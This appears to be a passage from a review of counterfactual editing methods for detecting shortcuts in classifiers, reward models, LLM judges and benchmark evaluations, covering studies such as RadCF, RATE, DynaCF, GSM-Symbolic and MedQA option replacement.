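Xing and colleagues then used RadCF to look for a shortcut based on the view in chest X-rays, which no mask could cover because it affects the whole image. The X-rays can pass through the patient from back to front, usually with the patient standing, or from front to back, often with the patient lying down. A classifier might use the view to predict an effusion, although the view is not a sign of disease.

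They built ten training sets in which the view predicted effusion more and more strongly. In the most biased set, 81.0% of the back-to-front images showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of the others. They trained classifiers on each set, switched the view in the test images and measured how often the predictions changed. This flip rate rose from 11% with the least biased set to 47% with the most biased, while the rate for ordinary alterations, such as small rotations and changes of colour, stayed flat. Even in the least biased set, effusions were nearly twice as common in one view as in the other.

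The control is incomplete because those ordinary alterations don't pass through the editor. Regenerating each image with its original view would have been a closer control. A constant editing flaw would not easily explain why the flip rate rises with the bias, but it could account for part of the flip rate at every level of bias.

In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues added view-switched images to the training data. At the strongest bias, this reduced the flip rate from 0.593 to 0.115. Duplicating the rare combinations of view and disease reduced it only to 0.468, and with ordinary augmentation it was 0.655. Adding the view-switched images did not lower the AUC on real images, which was 0.703 before and 0.712 after. The untreated flip rate varied widely between training runs, which may explain why 0.593 is higher than the 47% in the first experiment.

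The training images came from one version of RadCF and the test images from another, so that classifiers would not score better just by learning one editor's quirks. This is a sensible precaution, but both versions started from a generator trained on the same X-rays, so they may share some errors.

The edits also rest on two causal assumptions, that no unrecorded factor influences both the attributes and the image and that $u$ is independent of the attributes. Xing and colleagues concede a "likely violation" of the first assumption in real data and say that such data can't test it directly. Their account of how X-rays are taken suggests an example. Patients with severe effusions are less mobile, so more of them are X-rayed lying down, but the data record only whether a patient has an effusion, not its severity. An editor could therefore learn to associate front-to-back images with sicker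 lungs.

They did test the second assumption, by training simple classifiers to predict the attributes from $u$, the part of the image that was supposed to be independent of them. If it were independent, the AUC would be 0.5. For the version of RadCF that made the training images, the AUC was 0.967 for the view, 0.761 for sex and 0.571 for effusion, so the view could still be predicted from $u$ almost perfectly.

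Switching the view may also change how the disease appears in the image. After the switch, the judge's effusion label matched the original status in 73% of images, compared with 83% after a change of age. This gap doesn't prove that the editor altered the lungs, because the judge also makes mistakes on unedited images and uses a different classifier for each view. Still, the flip rates are better evidence that reliance on the view grew with the bias, and shrank after augmentation, than of how many predictions depended on the view.

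### Edits to everyday photographs

Automated edits began with simpler tasks, such as removing objects. *Towards Causal VQA* (Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz, 2019) tested models that answer questions about photographs. For a question about the colour of a surfboard, for instance, the software removed the person from the picture and painted over the gap. It removed only small objects that were not mentioned in the question or answer and that barely overlapped with those that were.

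Three models changed 17.9%, 7.9% and 6.5% of their answers on the edited images. The most accurate model was not the one that changed the fewest. Three people checked about 5,000 of the edited examples, and in 91% of cases all three agreed that the original answer was still correct, so a few of the changed answers may be justified.

Some wrong answers became right. For the least stable model, this happened in 6.9% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that random disturbances would do this in only 0.013% of cases, since the model has 3,000 answers to choose from. But this assumes that a disturbed model is equally likely to choose any of them. The right answer may often be a close second, and then a slight flaw in the repainting could be enough to make the model switch to it.

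They also removed one of the objects the model had to count, which should lower the answer by one. All three models failed this directional test in about 80% of cases.

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of edit as well. Their system, *LANCE*, writes a caption for a photograph and uses a language model to change one aspect of the caption, such as the background or the breed of a dog. A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match. As a control, they regenerated the photographs without changing the captions. The table gives the accuracy of four image classifiers.

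| Classifier | Original | Regenerated only | Random word changed | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNext | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Regeneration alone made almost no difference, so it can't explain the drops of 4 to 8 points. Edits that made the original label wrong might explain part of them. When 15 people rated 50 of the edited images, they found the original label still plausible 95% of the time. The remaining 5% is about as large as the drops. In one failure, the edit turned a typewriter labeled "space bar" into a stapler.

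Some edits also changed more than the caption did. When the language model replaced "woman" with "lifeguard", the image model made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. If a classifier's answer changed on that image, the tester couldn't tell which difference was responsible.

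## Rewriting text to change one attribute

A tester can change a name by replacing one word, but changing an attribute such as sentiment, helpfulness or tone requires rewriting the text, because these attributes are spread throughout it. A rewrite can easily change other things too. People wrote the first large collections of such edits.

### Edits by people

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and negative reviews as positive ones. The revised reviews had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. For example, one worker replaced "3 stars out of 10" with "8 stars out of 10".

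These edits change the evidence that should determine the answer and leave the suspected cues alone, so the prediction should change. The table gives accuracy for two classifiers trained on 1,707 original reviews.

| Classifier | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier using word frequencies | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% |

The linear classifier responded to many of the edits, even though its 51.0% accuracy is about what guessing would give. If it had ignored them all, it would have been right about exactly one review in each pair, and its two accuracies would add up to 100%. They add up to 131%, so its prediction changed for between 31% and 71% of the pairs. For BERT, the range is 70% to 95%. The linear classifier had given large weights to genre words such as "romantic" and "horror", which the workers had usually left in place.

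Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, preferred experts to crowd workers. For each of ten datasets, researchers who knew the task well, often the dataset's creators, made small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer. They did not look at any model's answers while editing, which avoids the selection problem of deflation. An original example and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model's *consistency* is the share of sets in which it gets every example right.

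Consistency was especially low for a parser, a program that works out which words in a sentence belong together. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs with "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs with "demanded". The parser got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it mostly picks whichever of the two words is more strongly associated with "with", and ignores the rest of the phrase.

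When an attribute should affect the output, the tester also needs to know by how much. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked workers to change one aspect of a restaurant review, such as the food or the noise, and leave the rest unchanged. This expanded 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts, and five people gave each text an overall rating from one to five stars. The table compares the average change in people's ratings with the average change in BERT's predictions when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

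| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, but when the service changes, BERT's predicted rating moves almost half a star more than it should. If restaurants with good service usually have good food, BERT may be using service partly as a proxy for food. An invariance test could not detect this, because the rating should change when the service does.

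### What people change by accident

Human edits usually change the intended attribute. In CEBaB, five people checked each edit, and a majority agreed with its intended aspect label 99% of the time. It is less certain that the edits change nothing else. Many were extensive, with one cluster of edit distances around 0.77, where 0 means no change.

Editors also disagree about what needs changing. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers and compared the positions that each had edited. On average, both workers had edited only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them had edited, and for the longest reviews only 16.2%. BERT learned to tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the revisions leave traces that a model could respond to.

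Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that crowdworkers rely on a few kinds of edit. In the training set of Kaushik and colleagues' natural language inference data, 2,760 edits replaced a short phrase, but only 200 added or removed a negation. A model trained on edits that insert words got 55.0% of the negation edits right, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. A test set made up of workers' favourite edits may therefore show little about how a model handles other kinds. Joshi and He also found that the edits strengthened the correlations of negation with contradiction and of shared wording with entailment, which they should have weakened.

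An edited text may also be harder to understand. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their datasets, with different people editing and answering. Their accuracy hardly changed on film reviews, but on Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4 after editing. The model's score fell from 70.5 to 55.4, and some of that drop may come from the added difficulty.

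The other limitation is that editing by hand is slow and expensive. Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about five minutes per review and earned $0.65 per revision, and the whole project cost $10,778. Gardner and colleagues needed one to three minutes per example for most datasets, but 15 minutes for the parsing dataset. Language models are far cheaper. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes 3,000 sentence pairs edited by Gemini 1.5 Pro. People checked 10% of them.

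### Why average rewards mislead

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is meant to indicate how good the response is. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have compared. If $R(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the model's probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))}}$$

Developers then train a language model to produce responses with high rewards. They also use reward models to pick the best of several responses and to evaluate other models. If people in the training data tended to prefer longer responses, a reward model might learn to reward length itself.

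The obvious way to measure this is to compare the average reward of long and short responses. Let $w_i$ be 1 if response $i$ has the attribute and 0 if not, and let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of responses of each kind. The *naive estimate* is

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1}R(x_i,y_i)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0}R(x_i,y_i)$$

Long responses may also be more accurate or better organised than short ones. The naive estimate includes the effects of these differences, so it can be large even if length itself has no effect on the reward model's score.

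### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, use a language model to rewrite each response so that only the attribute changes. Let $y_i'$ be the rewritten version of response $y_i$, which has the attribute if the original lacks it and lacks it if the original has it. The *single-rewrite estimate* is the average over all responses of

$$\tilde\delta_i=\begin{cases}R(x_i,y_i)-R(x_i,y_i') & \text{if the original has the attribute}\\ R(x_i,y_i')-R(x_i,y_i) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

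Rewriting a response to change one attribute lets us compare it with a version of itself, so differences between responses no longer affect the comparison. But the rewriter also changes other attributes. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typing errors, even when instructed to change nothing else.

Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each response a second time to restore the original value of the attribute, and compare the two rewrites. If $y_i''$ is the second rewrite, the *double-rewrite estimate* is the average of

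$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}R(x_i,y_i'')-R(x_i,y_i') & \text{if the original has the attribute}\\ R(x_i,y_i')-R(x_i,y_i'') & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

The original's reward no longer appears. As in Xiao and colleagues' background swaps, both versions in the comparison have been through the editor.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. The table shows the rewards for two reviews. In the first, they misspelled 30% of the words.

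| Start of the original | Starts with a vowel | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great to see smoe of" | Yes | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| "My girlfriend once brought around" | No | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

The first rewrite of the misspelled review begins "Great to see some of" and has no errors. The second begins "It was great to see some of", also without errors. If these two reviews were the whole dataset, the estimated effects of starting with a vowel would be:

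- Naive: $-7.6-(-5.2)=-2.4$.
- Single rewrite: $-7.6-(-5.6)=-2.0$ for the first review and $-5.2-(-5.2)=0$ for the second, an average of −1.0.
- Double rewrite: $-5.6-(-5.6)=0$ for the first and $-5.2-(-5.1)=-0.1$ for the second, an average of −0.05.

The rewriter also changed "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend" in the second review, because "An ex-girlfriend" starts with a vowel. The second rewrite kept "ex-girlfriend", so this change could not affect the double-rewrite comparison either.

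### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimate is right on average under two assumptions. Let $z$ be everything about a response that the rewriter never changes, such as topic, and let $\xi$ be the off-target features it may change, such as spelling.

They first assume that $\xi$ has the same distribution after every rewrite, whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute. They also assume that the reward is a sum of two parts, so that the effect of $\xi$ does not depend on the attribute:

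$$R=A(x,w,z)+B(x,\xi)$$

If $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the off-target features after the first and second rewrites, a response that started with the attribute contributes

$$\delta=A(x,1,z)-A(x,0,z)+B(x,\xi'')-B(x,\xi')$$

By the first assumption, the last two terms have the same average, so they cancel. What remains is the effect of the attribute.

Rewriting twice can increase the error if the rewriter's mistakes depend on the direction of the rewrite. In an invented example, a rewriter divides the text into paragraphs whenever it makes a review positive and merges it into a single block whenever it makes one negative. The reward model ignores sentiment, so the true effect of sentiment is zero, but it adds 0.5 for paragraphs. All the original reviews are single blocks, and half are positive. The single-rewrite estimate is 0 for the positive originals and 0.5 for the negative ones, an average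 of 0.25. The double-rewrite estimate always compares a positive version with paragraphs to a negative version without them, so it gives 0.5, which is twice the error.

The number of rewrites can matter too, because each comparison is between a text rewritten once and a text rewritten twice. Suppose each rewrite polishes the text slightly and adds 0.2 to the reward. If a response started with the attribute, the version with the attribute has been rewritten twice, so the estimate of the attribute's effect is 0.2 too high; otherwise, it is 0.2 too low. These errors cancel if half of the responses started with the attribute, but if 80% did, the overall estimate is 0.12 too high.

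The other assumption fails if the reward depends on the attribute only in well-written text. For example, the reward model might give every misspelled response −8, but give correctly spelled ones −5 if they are polite and −6 if they are not. If all the original responses are misspelled and the rewriter corrects every error, the double-rewrite estimate of the effect of politeness is 1, even though politeness has no effect on the rewards of the original responses. That estimate is correct for text as GPT-4o might write it, but wrong for a tester who wants to know how the reward model scores hurried human writing.

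Some of the rewrites that Reber and colleagues publish show how hard it is to change only one attribute. One response, labelled negative, asks what the user means by "task rabbit". GPT-4o's positive rewrite answers the user's question instead. The reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108, then fell to 0.094 when GPT-4o made the text negative again. The single-rewrite effect, which compares the original with the positive rewrite, is 0.031, and much of it probably comes from the added answer. The double-rewrite effect, which compares the two rewrites, is smaller, at 0.014, because both contain the answer.

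In another case, rewriting twice seems to do worse than rewriting once. A response was also labelled negative even though it calls bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. The positive rewrite calls it "wonderful" and the second rewrite calls it "disappointing", which does not restore the original sentiment. The effect is 0.002 with one rewrite and 0.052 with two. Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples of the rewrites and using only datasets where the attribute is well defined.

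### Tests with a known answer

In the full experiment with vowels, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words. The more errors they added, the more strongly the naive and single-rewrite estimates suggested that starting with a vowel lowers the reward. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier's output. This effect should be close to zero. They selected film reviews so that length and sentiment were unrelated at first, then increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the correlation grew, the naive estimate changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed the same.

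A third experiment examined helpfulness, which should raise the reward. The researchers made helpful responses more complex on average than unhelpful ones, which should not change the estimated effect of helpfulness. The naive estimate rose, while both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant.

The vowel experiment shows the problem with single rewrites most clearly, but it is also an easy case for the method. GPT-4o corrects spelling whether it is adding or removing an initial vowel, so the first assumption almost certainly holds. Making a text longer or more helpful is more likely to cause errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite.

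### Length bias

Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models and found that naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than double-rewrite estimates. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also compared a reward model with a later one whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, the improvement was smaller than it had seemed, and the newer model may penalise complexity.

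Their published samples include eight randomly chosen answers to questions from an online forum, with rewards before and after GPT-4o changed their length. The average effect of being longer is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how the difference can arise. One writer typed an answer about the history of video games mostly without capital letters. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.038 higher than the original but only 0.007 higher than GPT-4o's own shorter version, so most of the gain probably came from better writing.

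The result depends on what it means to lengthen a text and, as instructed, "change *nothing* else". Padding and new information both make a text longer, and a reward model may reasonably reward the new information. For example, when GPT-4o lengthened a list of the advantages of solid-state drives, it added explanations to the items. The estimate therefore describes the effect of lengthening a text the way GPT-4o does.

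A small effect of length also doesn't mean that a language model trained on these rewards will write concisely. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivities affect the behaviour of a model trained on it. If longer responses earn higher rewards because they contain more detail, training will still favour longer responses, even if length itself has no effect. Training can also lead the model to produce unusual responses that no rewritten dataset contains, and padding can raise the reward on some prompts even when its average effect is near zero.

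Rewriting is at least cheap enough to repeat for many attributes. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, or roughly an eighth of a cent per text. Kaushik and colleagues paid their workers more than 500 times as much per text.

### Filtering the edits

With so many automatic edits, nobody can check each one by hand. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, avoid free rewriting and use fixed rules instead. The rules remove headings and bullet points, shorten repetitive passages, or replace flattering and overconfident phrases with neutral ones. A program then rejects any edit that fails one of these checks:

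- The new text must not be empty or identical to the original.
- It must share at least 55% of its words with the original, or 75% for computer code and 85% for mathematics.
- For code and mathematics, every number must survive.

These checks catch badly damaged texts, but they can't establish that a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Deleting "not" from a 20-word sentence leaves 95% of the words in place and reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may share too few words with the original to pass.

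DynaCF uses the edits to train reward models. For each pair of responses, the *margin* is the reward of the response people preferred minus the reward of the other one. The program edits the preferred response in $K$ ways and calculates a sensitivity score:

$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m-m_k|+\mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[m_k<0]$$

Here, $m$ is the original margin, $m_k$ is the margin after edit $k$, and $\mu$ is a weight. Training then gives less influence to pairs with high scores. On the hard questions of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, this raised a small model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% and a larger model's from 49.8% to 54.4%.

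The score measures more than shortcuts. Its second term is meant to count reversed preferences, but it also counts pairs that the model already ranked wrongly before the edit, so some of the benefit may come from reducing the influence of difficult or mislabelled pairs. If no edit passes the checks, the score is zero. That is sensible in training, because the pair keeps its full weight, but a tester who averaged the scores would count untested pairs as evidence of robustness.

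A model's sensitivity to formatting or length changes during training, so scores from an earlier stage can be misleading. When the researchers calculated the scores only once, before training, the small model's accuracy on the hard questions fell to 38.5%, lower than with no reweighting.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use unconstrained rewrites for training. A language model makes a response better or worse in one relevant respect, such as factual accuracy. They concede that irrelevant features may change too, for example if a clearer answer is also longer. So they also pair the same two responses with an unrelated question and train the reward model to treat them as a tie, since neither answers that question. A tester could use the same comparison as a control. If the reward model still scores the longer response higher, the difference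 can't come from how well the responses answer the question.

### Measuring how strongly an opinion sways a judge

People also use language models as judges, for example to grade solutions to math problems. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the user's opinion influences the grade. It adds a sentence to each solution saying that the user thinks it is correct, thinks it is incorrect or is unsure. A fixed rule inserts the sentence, so the rest of the text stays the same.

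They measure the shift in *log-odds*, $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's probability that the solution is correct. Let $M(x_i^{s})$ be this probability when text $i$ has the shortcut value $s$, such as a particular opinion. The *shortcut strength* is the largest average shift, in either direction, between any two values:

$$\Delta=\max_{s,s'}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\operatorname{logit}M(x_i^{s})-\operatorname{logit}M(x_i^{s'})\Big)\right|$$

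The researchers use log-odds because, under two assumptions, changing the opinion shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every solution. The assumptions are that the opinion and the content of the solution are independent among solutions with the same label, and that the language model has learned the training distribution perfectly. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned models on data where one value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. By their formula, the shift should be $2\ln 19$, or about 5.9, enough to move a probability from 50% to 99.7%. They treat a strength below 0.5 as weak; a strength of 0.5 would move a probability from 50% to 62%.

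With real models, the shift may vary from problem to problem. An opinion might sway a model only on problems it can't solve, or make it agree more on some problems and less on others, so a tester should look at the spread of the shifts as well as the average.

Matton and colleagues use the measure to choose a correction. The model grades every edited version of a solution, and the method averages the results. If the shortcut seems weak, the method weights all versions equally, so it still corrects for the shortcut when the measure underestimates its strength. They tested six language models on data that reversed the link between opinion and correctness used in fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, the models had an average AUC of only 0.113, so they usually rated incorrect solutions above correct ones. Averaging over the three opinions with equal weights raised this to 0.609.

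Otherwise, the method may weight each version by the probability the language model assigns to its text, after first checking whether one shortcut value receives a median weight above 0.8. A median that high can mean that edits towards that value are more fluent or shorter than edits towards another, but it can also mean that the value really is more common.

This check matters more in the other task, where the model decides from a biography whether a person is an attorney or a paralegal, and Claude Opus rewrites the biography to change the person's gender. If a tester compared an original biography for one gender with a rewrite for the other, any polishing by Claude would count as an effect of gender, just as corrected spelling did in the single-rewrite estimate.

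## Altering the questions put to language models

Developers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions may be in a model's training data. The model could then solve a maths problem by recalling the answer, or by repeating the steps that solved a similar problem. The spurious feature is the question's resemblance to one in the training data.

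To test for this shortcut, researchers alter the question and check whether the model still answers correctly. A lower score can also have other causes. Some depend on the edit, but chance can affect the score whichever edit is used.

| Edit | Correct answer afterwards | Main alternative to a memorised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Same | Answers that vary with any change in wording |
| New numbers | A new number | Harder arithmetic |
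| Irrelevant sentence added | Same | The sentence seems to matter |
| Options shuffled | Same option, new letter | Preference for a position |
| Right option replaced | "None of the other answers" | Rejecting every option is harder than picking the best |
| Small change that requires a new method | A new answer | The new problem is harder |

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Each template includes a formula for the new answer and conditions on the numbers, such as requiring a whole-number answer. Automated checks confirmed that the original numbers gave the original answer. People then read ten random versions from each template and reviewed any question that fewer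 than two models had answered correctly.

The researchers tested 25 models, most of them small. The table shows some of the results. The last column is for questions that also contain an irrelevant sentence.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
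| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some test questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models try to replicate solution steps from their training rather than reason logically.

### Is the drop larger than chance?

A model that gets 80% of such questions right in the long run will often score anywhere from 72% to 88% on a set of 100. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) allowed for this variation and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, while one did significantly better. They also compared models as a group, using two sets of seven from different families, and found weak evidence of a decline (p = 0.047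 and 0.078).

Two of those four significant differences are doubtful. The table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives the basic and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7B the same score and standard deviation on the new questions, though their scores on the originals differ by 17 points. The same is true of the two versions of Llama 3 8B, whose scores on the originals differ by 13 points. The large drop for basic Gemma-7B and the large gain for basic Llama 3 8B may therefore come from a mistake in the table.

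In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. The critics treat each answer as a weighted coin toss. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who understands a question will answer it correctly whatever the names are, so the useful figure is how often a model that solved the original also solves a renamed version. Gemma2-9b sometimes failed renamed versions of questions it had solved.

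Comparing each question with its own edited version reveals more than comparing total scores, but a changed answer shows only that the model is sensitive to the wording. If the model had memorised the originals, more answers should change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If its answers were just unstable, the changes would roughly cancel out and accuracy would stay about the same.

### Are the new numbers harder?

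One GSM8K question has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings among a total of 62 toys. The template based on it sets the total between 100 and 500, so it can't produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two models add numbers of different lengths, then estimated how often each would get all three of the question's calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. This gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the gap was 0.8 points.

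Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions. The model's calculations were correct 98.9% of the time on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. If a solution takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 95.7% to 93.4%. That would explain about 2 of the 8 points the model lost.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, which gave them the answer to every question. They confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers. To separate this from other effects, they fitted the following equation for each model:

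$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{correct})=\beta_0+\beta_1 v+\beta_2\gamma+u_t$$

Here $v$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ allows some templates to be harder than others. The arithmetic burden, $\gamma$, is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, minus its average. If larger numbers explain the whole drop, $\beta_1$ should be close to zero.

Without $\gamma$, the change in accuracy was significant for 8 of the 20 models, compared with about one expected by chance. With $\gamma$, four of those eight remained significant. Arithmetic may not explain the whole change in the other four, because with only 100 templates, a real effect can easily fail to reach significance.

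The causes also seem to differ between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so it probably struggled with the calculations. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns. However, their drops also disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt were worded differently. This is hard to explain if the models had memorised the test questions, which stayed the same. The researchers acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to formatting could also explain the drops.

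Newer models show little of this drop. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 of the altered problems. Its accuracy was 1.3 points lower than on the originals, and for 1.8% of problems it solved the original but failed the altered version. GPT-4o already showed almost no drop in 2024.

### A sentence that should not matter

For GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a statement to math problems that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

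These drops are far too large to be due to chance, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for all 25 models. The results don't fit a simple account of pattern matching, though. Most models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the extra sentence, whereas a model that only copied patterns should have copied the steps in those solutions.

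Another explanation is that the models treated the sentence as relevant because people usually mention a fact for a reason. A reader might likewise suppose that the small kiwis should not be counted. Some errors are harder to justify this way. Another question gives current prices, mentions that they were 10% lower last year, and asks what a shopper would pay now. The model o1-preview took 10% off the current prices.

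*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, tests this explanation. Because the original sentences were never released, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each sentence was irrelevant, and accepted 117. For example, it rejected a remark that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could change the points total.

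With all the new sentences, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. With only the accepted sentences, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o version was the one available when the original paper came out, so its drop disappeared because of the choice of sentences, not because the model had improved.

This suggests that much of the original drop occurred because the irrelevance assumption failed. The evidence is limited because the sentences are new and a sample of 117 could miss a drop of a few points. The filter may also have removed some real errors. GPT-5.5 rejected the remark that some items "were on sale for €12 each" last month, though most people would ignore an old price. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 36% of the same sentences, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the drop was still indistinguishable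 from zero, so the result doesn't depend on the stricter filter. Giving the questions to people would show which sentences mislead a careful reader.

### Shuffling and replacing the options

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question changes the letter of the correct answer but not its content, so nobody needs to verify the new answer unless an option refers to another by letter. It can expose a model that has memorised the letter or prefers a certain position, as the two small models that scored below chance without images apparently did.

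*A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* gave five models an exam with its options in five random orders, and every model averaged above 80%. A high average makes it unlikely that a model depends mainly on the order, but its answers to individual questions may still change. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* looked at the consistency of eight models on four sets of clinical questions and found substantial problems, particularly in smaller models.

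Replacing the correct option is a more drastic edit. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, and the researchers kept the 68 questions for which it was. Without this check, the answer key could have been wrong for up to 32 of the 100 questions.

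| Model | Original | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The table combines three models because the paper's text and its own table differ on which model had which drop. All the drops are too large to be due to chance. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because both require the same clinical reasoning.

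Replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers" can change the reasoning a question requires. A model can answer the original version by comparing the options and choosing the best one, even if it is unsure of the diagnosis, but in the new version it has to decide that every specific option is wrong. If the question asks for the most appropriate treatment, choosing the best remaining treatment may also be a reasonable reading of the task. And if "none of the other answers" is rarely correct in the exams a model has seen, the model may have learned to avoid it, which would be a different shortcut from memorising medical questions.

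A useful control would replace a wrong option with "none of the other answers" and keep the right one. If accuracy stayed the same, the presence of the phrase alone could not explain the drop seen when it replaces the right option. Doctors' scores on the original questions and on those with the right option replaced would also show how much harder the replacement makes them.

### A small change that alters the method

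Changing the numbers in a problem usually leaves the method of solution the same, so a model can pass the test by applying memorised steps. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, therefore made two versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The original method still solves the simple version, but the hard version requires a different method even though it looks almost the same as the original. Both versions have new answers, so repeating the old answer is always wrong.

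Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the versions, and a second person checked each answer. The researchers also reviewed every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from the answer key and confirmed that the key was right.

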